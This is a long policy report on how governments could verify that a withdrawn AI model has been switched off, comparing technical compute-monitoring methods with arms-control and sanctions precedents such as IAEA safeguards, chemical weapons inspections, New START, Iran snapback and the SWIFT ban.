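In attestation, a chip provides evidence of what runs on it by signing statements with a private key stored inside it. "Secure boot" lets the chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues propose certificates that link each answer to the model and input that produced it, and outline a way to keep the operator from deleting certificates or failing to make them. A verifier could then search the certificates for the withdrawn model, but recognising weights that the operator has disguised is an unsolved problem.

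Certificates show only what the reporting chips did, and their signatures can be trusted only if those chips are secure. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could get around current versions, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

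Separate monitoring devices don't rely on the AI chips' own security. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines, which the verifier can compare with the work the operator declared. Capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the hardware that connects them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture this traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and doesn't attempt to find undeclared computers.

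Power meters are simpler, but they miss small uses. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A 1% error in measuring that power equals the consumption of about 1,000 chips. Answering users' questions efficiently with one copy of a model takes dozens to a few hundred closely connected chips, so several copies could run within that error.

Inspectors could learn more from the same meters if they first knew what permitted work looks like. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector briefly examine the code while the data centre runs an approved model, and record the centre's patterns of power use and network traffic. If later readings differed, the inspector would return. This method would probably be better at detecting a new kind of work than at distinguishing two similar models.

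A power cut is much better evidence of a complete shutdown. If a building receives no power from the grid or its backup supply, its chips aren't running anything. An operator can also disconnect only the AI chips and let inspectors or cameras confirm it. Scher and Thiergart say one fairly convincing sign would be chips stacked on a table, away from the racks they need to operate. They recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings, so that cutting the power doesn't stop other services.

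### Repeating some of the work

If the data centre stays on, the verifier can check what the centre did by repeating some of the work. The provider stores users' questions, the model's answers and the weights. The verifier chooses records at random and reruns them in a secured cluster. If a record names an older model but the withdrawn model produced the answer, the new answer will usually differ from the stored one. Even an honest provider's answers may not match exactly, because the same model can produce slightly different results on different runs. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation.

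The random sample must come from records that account for nearly all of the chips' time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips all day, or 240,000 chip-hours, and checked records account for 228,000 of them. The unaccounted-for 12,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running all day, enough to serve a model to many people.

The gap could have an innocent cause. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job might take 1.5 times as many operations as its declared size suggests. The verifier needs a good estimate of how many operations the job should have taken, and engineers can't yet estimate this reliably when the operator is trying to deceive them. Baker and colleagues also list tests for fabricated records as an open problem.

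Re-running exposes the weights and users' data to the cluster, so the verifier and the provider both have to secure the cluster. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the provider controls what information leaves the building, ideally only a short result such as "pass" or "fail".

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a system that governments could use to check an agreement on AI. In the case of a stop, the system would have to establish four things:

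- The provider's records of its declared computing are accurate.
- None of that declared computing uses the withdrawn model.
- Known data centres do no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large dispersed collection of chips, that could run the model.

A violator will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around, so monitoring known data centres extremely well achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

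| Layer | What it could contribute to checking a stop | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct record of which model ran | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Signs of traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | Some versions could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
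| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Unexplained computing and false records | Could be added to existing chips; unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of continued use | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies and accidental disclosures | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the provider's help | Already in use; other countries may be unable to check it |

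The authors think people will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their positive conclusion also applies only to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. One rule they consider is a halt to large-scale deployment of a dangerous model.

A complete stop is harder to check because a small group can run an existing model on far fewer chips. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Someone in such a large group might report a secret attempt to build a model, but a few loyal employees might be enough to keep a finished one running. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that staff reports would reliably reveal small-scale use. They also doubt that power sensors would, for the reason already given. They think only chip security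 features and network taps might work at that scale. So the methods governments could introduce soonest are poorly suited to proving that nobody is running a model.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long individual methods would take to design and put into use. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The second column applies their methods to checking that access has stopped.

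| Method | Use in checking a stop | Feasibility | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Learning of secret use | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of AI chips and their locations | Knowing which machines to check | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring what enters and leaves data centres | Noticing if chips disappear | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power and network traffic | Finding large undeclared use | High | 1 to 3 years |
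| Accounting for all chip time | Finding unexplained work | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Protected areas in chips that run only approved code | Confirming which model is running | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Re-running samples of work | Finding false records | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Re-running work without leaking secrets | Medium | 1 to 6 years |

The authors have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume a global effort with political determination comparable to that of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such effort has followed since they made the estimates in November 2024, so the methods they expected to take one year cannot be assumed ready two years later.

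Two papers from 2026 support this caution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals still depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". *How to Catch a GPU* examines whether monitoring specialised AI chips is technically feasible, but does not cover consumer graphics chips or legal and commercial obstacles. Identity tests are further along in practice, since researchers have already tried them on commercial services.

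### Closed to the public, or off altogether

A verifier can already build a reasonably strong case that a model is closed to the public. The verifier would need well-disguised test requests, identity tests on the provider's other models, and confirmations from every known host and reseller. Audited logs would strengthen the case. A few customers might still have access, but probably not a large share.

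None of this shows whether the provider's own staff are using the model. To find out, the verifier would have to monitor the provider's research machines as well as those that serve customers. A government may also have a copy on its own computers, perhaps at a military site where it won't admit foreign inspectors. If that government ordered everyone else to stop, other countries might have to rely on leaks and intelligence to learn whether it had stopped too.

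To show that nobody is running the model, a verifier has to know where every usable copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside the data centre that trained the model, or in a few others, and monitoring those buildings closely. They rate the feasibility of this as medium and estimate it would take one to five years. The security would have to withstand the host country's officials as well as outside thieves.

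They also describe encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can use them, which depends on keeping those chips' keys secret. Another option is to keep a small but essential part of the model in a monitored data centre, so that the rest is useless on its own. This works only if nobody can rebuild the missing part. They estimate one to five years for this option too.

Providers would have to adopt these arrangements before access stops. By the time Commerce sent its letter about Fable 5, a verifier would already have had to account for copies in at least two countries.

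### Hidden data centres and copied weights

Deleting the known copies of a model doesn't prove that no others exist. Stored data takes up little space and is easy to hide, but running a large model requires specialised chips, electricity and cooling. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to account for how chips are used.

Even a large group of chips can be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and detect its heat, but they probably can't tell whether it contains AI chips or ordinary servers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, distinguishes this kind of remote observation from "chip-use verification", which shows what particular chips are doing. A verifier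 looking for a hidden copy needs remote observation to find the building and chip-use verification to learn what runs there.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find secret data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new ones there and track each sale. But millions of chips were already in use when they wrote, and nobody had tracked them centrally. Governments would have to find these through declarations, sales records, inspections and informants.

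Most of this work aims to detect the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips. A thief who has copied a finished model may need only a few hundred chips to run it, and those would be much harder to notice. A small model may run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be infeasible for an authority to control all such consumer hardware. If the developer has published the weights, no method described here could show that everyone has stopped using them. A verifier could at most report that the official service is closed and that the large data centres it monitors aren't running the model.

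## How arms control and sanctions decide who may act and who checks

An inspector who finds a banned model still running usually has no power to switch it off. Arms control treaties have separated inspection from enforcement for decades. Typically, a government declares what it has, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, a council of member states judges whether anyone broke the rules, and a different body decides how to respond. With sanctions, the decision to act comes before the checking.

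| Arrangement | Who declares | Who inspects | Who judges | Who may act | How a government can block or contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The inspected country | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency's 35-nation Board of Governors | Mainly the UN Security Council | Refuse access, or veto action in the Council |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The accusing country gives its reasons | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its 41-member Executive Council | All members together, or the Security Council | Win a three-quarters vote against the inspection |
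| Nuclear test ban, not yet in force | Mostly nobody; sensors supply the data | The treaty's own organisation | Its 51-member Executive Council | All members together, or the UN | Persuade 22 council members to withhold approval |
| New START | The US and Russia, to each other | Each other's inspectors | Each country for itself | Each country for itself | Stop admitting inspectors |
| UN sanctions on Iran | Governments report on enforcement | A panel of experts | A Security Council committee | The Council, or a country that triggers "snapback" | Object in the committee, or dispute the trigger |
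| EU ban on SWIFT bank messaging | Nobody | National authorities | The EU's courts | EU governments, unanimously | Vote against it; a bank can sue |

### Nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check warehouse stock. If a plant began the year with 100 kg of uranium, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, it should now hold 105 kg. If the inspectors measure 104 kg, they have to work out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or someone diverted it. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, but neither can prevent a diversion. When Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, the IAEA knew immediately that it was losing part of its record but couldn't see what happened afterwards.

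Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and drew conclusions for 179 states. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reports to the Board of Governors, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations.

According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board found Iran in "non-compliance" on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council for that breach until 9 September 2026, after nearly 15 months of war and diplomacy, when it passed a separate resolution by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

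The Council doesn't have to respond to a referral. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This time Russia and China, which can each veto a Council resolution, joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis".

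Iran can also resist more simply, by keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador told the Board that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Its president said that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In October 2026 it still couldn't verify what had become of this stock, and its inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station.

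### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The procedure is fast:

1. The accusing country sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and tells the accused country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.
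3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, and neither country in the dispute may vote.
4. The inspectors report the facts, and how far the accused country cooperated.
5. The Council decides whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

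Blocking the inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, so the accused country needs 31 votes against it. If both countries in the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a country that suspects a test can request an inspection, but it must base the request on data from this network or on its own lawful monitoring. The accused country has 72 hours to explain. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of its 51 members vote for it.

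To see the difference, imagine both councils divided in the same proportions, with neither country in the dispute sitting on the chemical weapons council.

| How the council divides | Chemical weapons, 41 members | Test ban, 51 members |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| A quarter for, a quarter against, the rest abstain | 10 for, 10 against: goes ahead | 13 for, 13 against: no inspection |
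| A bare majority for | 21 for, 20 against: goes ahead | 26 for, 25 against: no inspection |
| Three fifths for | 25 for, 16 against: goes ahead | 31 for, 20 against: goes ahead |
| Seven tenths against | 12 for, 29 against: goes ahead | 15 for, 36 against: no inspection |
| Four fifths against | 8 for, 33 against: stopped | 10 for, 41 against: no inspection |

To stop a chemical weapons inspection, the accused country needs 31 governments willing to defend it openly. Under the test ban, the accuser needs 30 supporters, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. The difference matters because a small country will often abstain rather than offend a powerful one. Diplomats call the chemical rule a "red light" procedure, since votes are needed to stop the inspection, and the test-ban rule a "green light" procedure, since votes are needed to start it.

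Once inspectors are in the country, the test ban switches to a red-light rule. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole Council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling, however, again requires the Council's approval.

The chemical weapons rule accepts some needless inspections to miss fewer violations. This is reasonable when a needless inspection disrupts a factory for a few days. Needlessly stopping an AI model could cut off hospitals in dozens of countries, so a government that likes the red-light rule for inspections, which go ahead unless members vote to block them, might still want a green-light rule for stops, which would require a vote of approval first.

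Countries may not request inspections even when the voting rule makes them easy to get. No country had ever requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the US-led coalition should have done so in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria over the chemical attack in Douma. An accusing country may prefer its own intelligence, or fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. On-site inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty aren't available yet. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, says they will become possible once the treaty enters into force, which has been pending since 1996. The treaty still needs ratification by countries including the United States and China.

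### New START: two rivals and no judge

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the non-profit NTI. The two governments checked compliance themselves, without international inspectors. They regularly exchanged data on their forces, and each could inspect the other's declared sites up to 18 times a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

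Up to ten of those inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random choices would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A country that cheated might well have escaped detection for a year, but it would have faced the same risk every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the rules allowed each inspection team "two rolls of adhesive tape", and this level of detail left little room for disputes during an inspection.

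Bigger disagreements went to a joint commission that had to meet at least twice a year and had no neutral member to break a tie. Each government therefore judged the other's compliance for itself, and if it was dissatisfied, its main remedy was to stop cooperating too.

New START inspections stopped by agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States it was suspending inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American officials could still watch by satellite, but they became less certain of what Russia had. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. Inspectors might have settled whether it did.

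New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never replied to Russia before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but no talks on one were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

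### Confirming a fact without learning a secret

Governments and companies are more willing to admit inspectors if they can hide whatever the treaty doesn't cover. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still let them check what they came to check. During a challenge inspection, for instance, a chemical company can cover equipment, log off its computers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. A host that offers less than full access has to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance some other way, and the final report records how much the host cooperated.

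New START used an even simpler method. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the cones that carry the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them. The covers kept inspectors from learning the cones' shape.

Inspectors can't tell whether a covered object is a real warhead by looking at it. A radiation detector could show this, but its full reading would reveal how the warhead is built. From 1996, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on an information barrier, a device that sits between the detector and the inspector. It takes the full reading but shows only a green or red light, which can indicate, for example, whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

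Neither side has much reason to trust a box the other built. The host worries that the box secretly stores the reading, and the inspector worries that it always shows green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of checking warheads that never records the secret design. The inspector compares a suspect object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a randomly chosen missile. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's reading up to an agreed total. In an invented example, a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one position and the agreed total is 1,000, so the host preloads 700. With a genuine warhead, every detector then shows about 1,000, and the inspector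 learns nothing about the design. A fake that added 450 counts at that position would give a reading of 1,150.

A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on the genuine warhead. A host who cheats this way has a 50% chance of going undetected once, and about a 3% chance of going undetected five times in a row.

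The secured cluster that would re-run an AI provider's records and report only "pass" or "fail" is an information barrier in this sense. It needs a trusted reference too, either a genuine copy of the withdrawn model or a reliable fingerprint of it.

### Snapback, and who may trigger it

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions, but included a way to bring them back, known as snapback. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, explains the procedure:

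1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return automatically.

The vote is on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back, where it would normally block them. Russia and China therefore can't use their vetoes to protect Iran. Sedehi calls this a "reverse veto". It left Iran's defenders with little to contest except who sent the notification and whether that country was entitled to send it.

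The United States tested this first. President Trump had taken it out of the deal in May 2018, but on 20 August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's non-performance anyway. The United States argued that it was still a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one and the Council had never removed the name. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, mostly on the grounds that a country that has left a deal no longer participates in it. The Council's presidents for August and September, Indonesia and Niger, declined to act on the notification.

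On 19 September 2020 the United States declared that UN sanctions on Iran had returned. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote that he could not proceed while it was uncertain whether they had, and almost every government carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The claim relied on a literal reading of the Security Council resolution, which had some merit because the drafters could have explicitly excluded a country that left the nuclear deal. But UN sanctions work only if other governments enforce them, and almost all of those governments had decided for themselves that the US declaration was invalid.

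Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Mishra (2025) reports that it got only four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, so nobody had to use a veto. Russia and China also proposed a six-month delay, which failed a week later. By the Europeans' count the sanctions returned on 28 September. (Some reports give the 27th, because it was still the evening before in New York.)

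Sedehi describes three objections raised by Iran, Russia and China. The first was that the Europeans had acted in bad faith by going ahead even though Iran had signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. But Iran signed it twelve days after the notification, and the resolution doesn't allow a late concession to stop the countdown.

The second objection is stronger. The deal had a procedure for disputes that took 50 days in all: 15 before a joint commission, 15 before foreign ministers, 15 before an advisory board and five more for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The Europeans had begun the process in 2020, but the commission never met to consider the complaint and the later steps never happened. They had also once rejected Iran's reasons for cutting back its commitments because Iran had skipped the same procedure. They could reply that the snapback paragraph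 mentions only a notification and 30 days. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the two should arguably be read together.

The third was that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions, and so could not rely on it. Lawyers call this the clean hands doctrine. The International Court of Justice has generally not accepted arguments based on it, and Sedehi thinks the complaint would be better framed as one about reciprocity and good faith.

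No court has ruled on any of this. Russia, China and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the UN sanctions ended permanently with it. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, rejecting a new report by Guterres on the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

The dispute has reached the UN's website. In 2020 the UN's staff waited for the Council to agree. By February 2026 the Iran sanctions committee's page described the measures as back in force, and Russia had demanded that the UN remove the announcement, arguing that UN staff shouldn't take sides. A public register of valid stop orders could face the same problem if governments disagreed about who was entitled to add an entry.

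### Sanctions that nobody monitors

The reverse veto protected the return of the sanctions but not the means of checking compliance with them. All the Council's members sit on the sanctions committee, which decides by consensus. Any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days of the chair proposing it. Russia and China can therefore prevent the committee from adding a company to the list, or even from agreeing on an agenda.

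The committee was also supposed to have a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates the UN had put forward. On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that by then the Council had gone a year without a panel.

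Eleven members voted for that resolution and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, so the Council could not appoint its own inspector. On 27 October the Council split the same way over whether to adopt the agenda for a meeting with Grossi. No country can veto a procedural decision, so the agenda passed and the Council could hear from him.

The dispute spread to committees unrelated to Iran, and the Council couldn't agree on who should lead any of them in 2026. Its elected members called this "the longest delay in the council's history", according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). In March the United States, as that month's Council president, took over the functions of the Iran committee's chair and drafted a report itself, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*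 (2026). The whole committee was supposed to produce that report, and the United States was a party to the dispute.

Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Without a panel, each government has to rely on its own or others' intelligence to know who is breaking them. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how the United States, Britain, France and Germany could avoid the veto by running a monitoring team with others outside the UN. Governments did this for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024. By 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Russia and China couldn't veto its reports, but they probably wouldn't accept them as neutral.

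### SWIFT and an order that anyone can read

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. A bank that loses access keeps its money but finds it much harder to send any abroad. Like a hosted AI model, and unlike a missile, SWIFT is a service that customers all over the world depend on but that someone else runs and can switch off.

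On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU published a regulation that banned providing such messaging services to seven Russian banks from 12 March. The ban also covered Russian companies more than half owned by those banks. Anyone could read the regulation in the EU's Official Journal, including the date, the legal basis and the names of the banks. A listed bank could challenge it in the EU's General Court.

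Because the list was public, critics could immediately argue about its omission of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, through which European companies paid for gas. The EU added Sberbank in June. SWIFT also had a much easier job than Anthropic did with its foreign users, since every bank on the network has its own code. If a bank that was supposed to be disconnected kept sending messages, thousands of other banks would soon notice.

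The ten days' notice let banks and their customers prepare, including the listed banks. Such notice may be tolerable when the aim is lasting economic pressure, but it would defeat an order meant to stop an attack already under way.

SWIFT has also cut banks off without such an order. In November 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. No EU regulation required this, and the EU's blocking statute even covered those sanctions. SWIFT called the step regrettable and said it had acted for the stability of the global financial system. The Iranian banks lost the same service that the Russian banks would lose in 2022, but they had no published order to read or challenge in court.

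### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on checking AI agreements, compared nuclear arms control with possible AI treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He found that in both fields governments would have to restrict companies as well as each other, protect secrets, plan for well-funded cheats and, across whole countries, keep track of equipment that also has harmless uses. The main difference he saw was that governments cared less about the risks of AI and so would probably be less willing to accept costly or intrusive checks, though he thought this might change.

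Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation would include affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly. This conclusion applies to developing models, and checking that a finished one has been switched off is harder, mainly because of what an inspector can count.

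Chips can be counted much like uranium, because a chip that goes to Malaysia is no longer in Taiwan. The auditor's sum for a uranium plant therefore also works for a stock of chips and the hours they run. It doesn't work for model weights, because someone who copies them still has the original. If inspectors found all 440.9 kg of Iran's enriched uranium in one tunnel, they would know that none of it was elsewhere, but if they found one copy of a model, they wouldn't know how many others existed. A one-terabyte model could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

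*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, while nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. Attempts to interpret a model's internal workings haven't yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious objection to any treaty that would require inspectors to agree that a model is dangerous. It matters less when inspectors only have to check that a model already judged dangerous is off, because they can measure the chips and electricity that a large model uses.

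Speed is a bigger problem. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to go from its finding on Iran to a referral. Snapback takes 30 days, and the test ban treaty's council has four days to decide whether to send inspectors. Even in a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it into the site. By contrast, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of Commerce's letter. Slow procedures can still deter a government from a weapons programme that takes years, because the punishment arrives before the programme is finished. They do much less to stop a thief copying weights or an agent already inside another company's network.

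Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. Companies own most of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects and many of the reactors that the IAEA visits. In each case, the government has promised to let inspectors in and must make the company comply. But a treaty that bound only governments would still leave an AI provider free to cut off foreign customers, unless those governments agreed to regulate that power.

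Most countries that use these models would also lack the leverage that kept New START going for as long as it did. Russia and the United States each admitted inspectors because each wanted to inspect the other. Kenya has no leading AI model of its own that it could let Americans inspect in exchange for inspecting an American data centre. It could threaten to restrict sales in Kenya, but the provider might care little about that market, and Kenyan users would lose the service if Kenya followed through.

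## Institutions proposed for stop decisions about AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules on advanced AI models in an essay of 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter reached the company. He asked for testing as rigorous as that for cars, aircraft and drugs. The release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

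The June letter led to the reversal of a release without a new law, an independent tester or a known standard. Several proposals, some older than the letter, would supply those missing parts. They differ on who could trigger a stop, who would verify it, who could appeal and what would happen if a major state refused to take part.

### A national law with compulsory tests

Under a law like the one Amodei wants, a government office would trigger the stop after an outside tester found a model unsafe. Somebody would still have to check that the company had withdrawn the model. Such a law would normally let the company appeal to a court, and its wording would determine whether a customer in Madrid could also appeal.

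OpenAI has proposed a weaker law. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate advanced models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also warns about undefined terms such as "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

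*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory review mainly because it would be predictable and treat companies equally. It argues that politicised decisions slow innovation and may also let more dangerous models onto the market.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting AI companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Anthropic can afford outside testing more easily than a start-up can. Congress could spare most start-ups by limiting the tests to the most capable models. Ferguson's warning is a good reason to draft the law carefully, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

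If China declined to adopt similar tests, an American law could still keep an untested Chinese model off the American market. It couldn't stop a company in Nairobi from using that model, or retrieve the weights if the developer had published them.

### Steps short of a shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new review agency with CAISI as its technical core, and a separate law that lets the government act on the agency's findings. He wants both because an evaluator without legal authority leaves officials reaching for unsuitable emergency tools, while authority without a credible evaluator leads to orders based on unchecked claims. The remedy would depend on the danger:

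- For a narrow jailbreak, the company would patch the model and monitor its use.
- If the model gave wrongdoers moderate help, the company would narrow access and keep fuller logs.
- If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government would restrict access temporarily and require a fix.
- For an acute threat to national security, it would issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

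In June, Anthropic regarded the problem as a narrow jailbreak, while officials feared the capability behind the safeguards. Rasser's scheme would have required someone independent to test the claim and record the result, though it wouldn't have made the two sides agree.

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible, acute threat emerged later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim against the results it already held, and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision within 30 days. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, so a 72-hour review starting then could have run until Monday evening, with Fable 5 still available to the people officials were worried about. The temporary order could then have lasted longer than the real one, which ended after 18 days. Customers would get a restriction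 proportionate to the danger, written reasons, and a deadline for the government to justify the order or drop it.

The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review its orders. Rasser doesn't say whether a customer such as Legion LegalTech could bring a case. The agency would check a company's plan for fixing the problem, but he doesn't describe how it would confirm that the company had cut off the right users.

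CAISI would need to be much larger. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites estimates that it needs $84 million to $100 million a year. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, so a larger agency would start with some experience.

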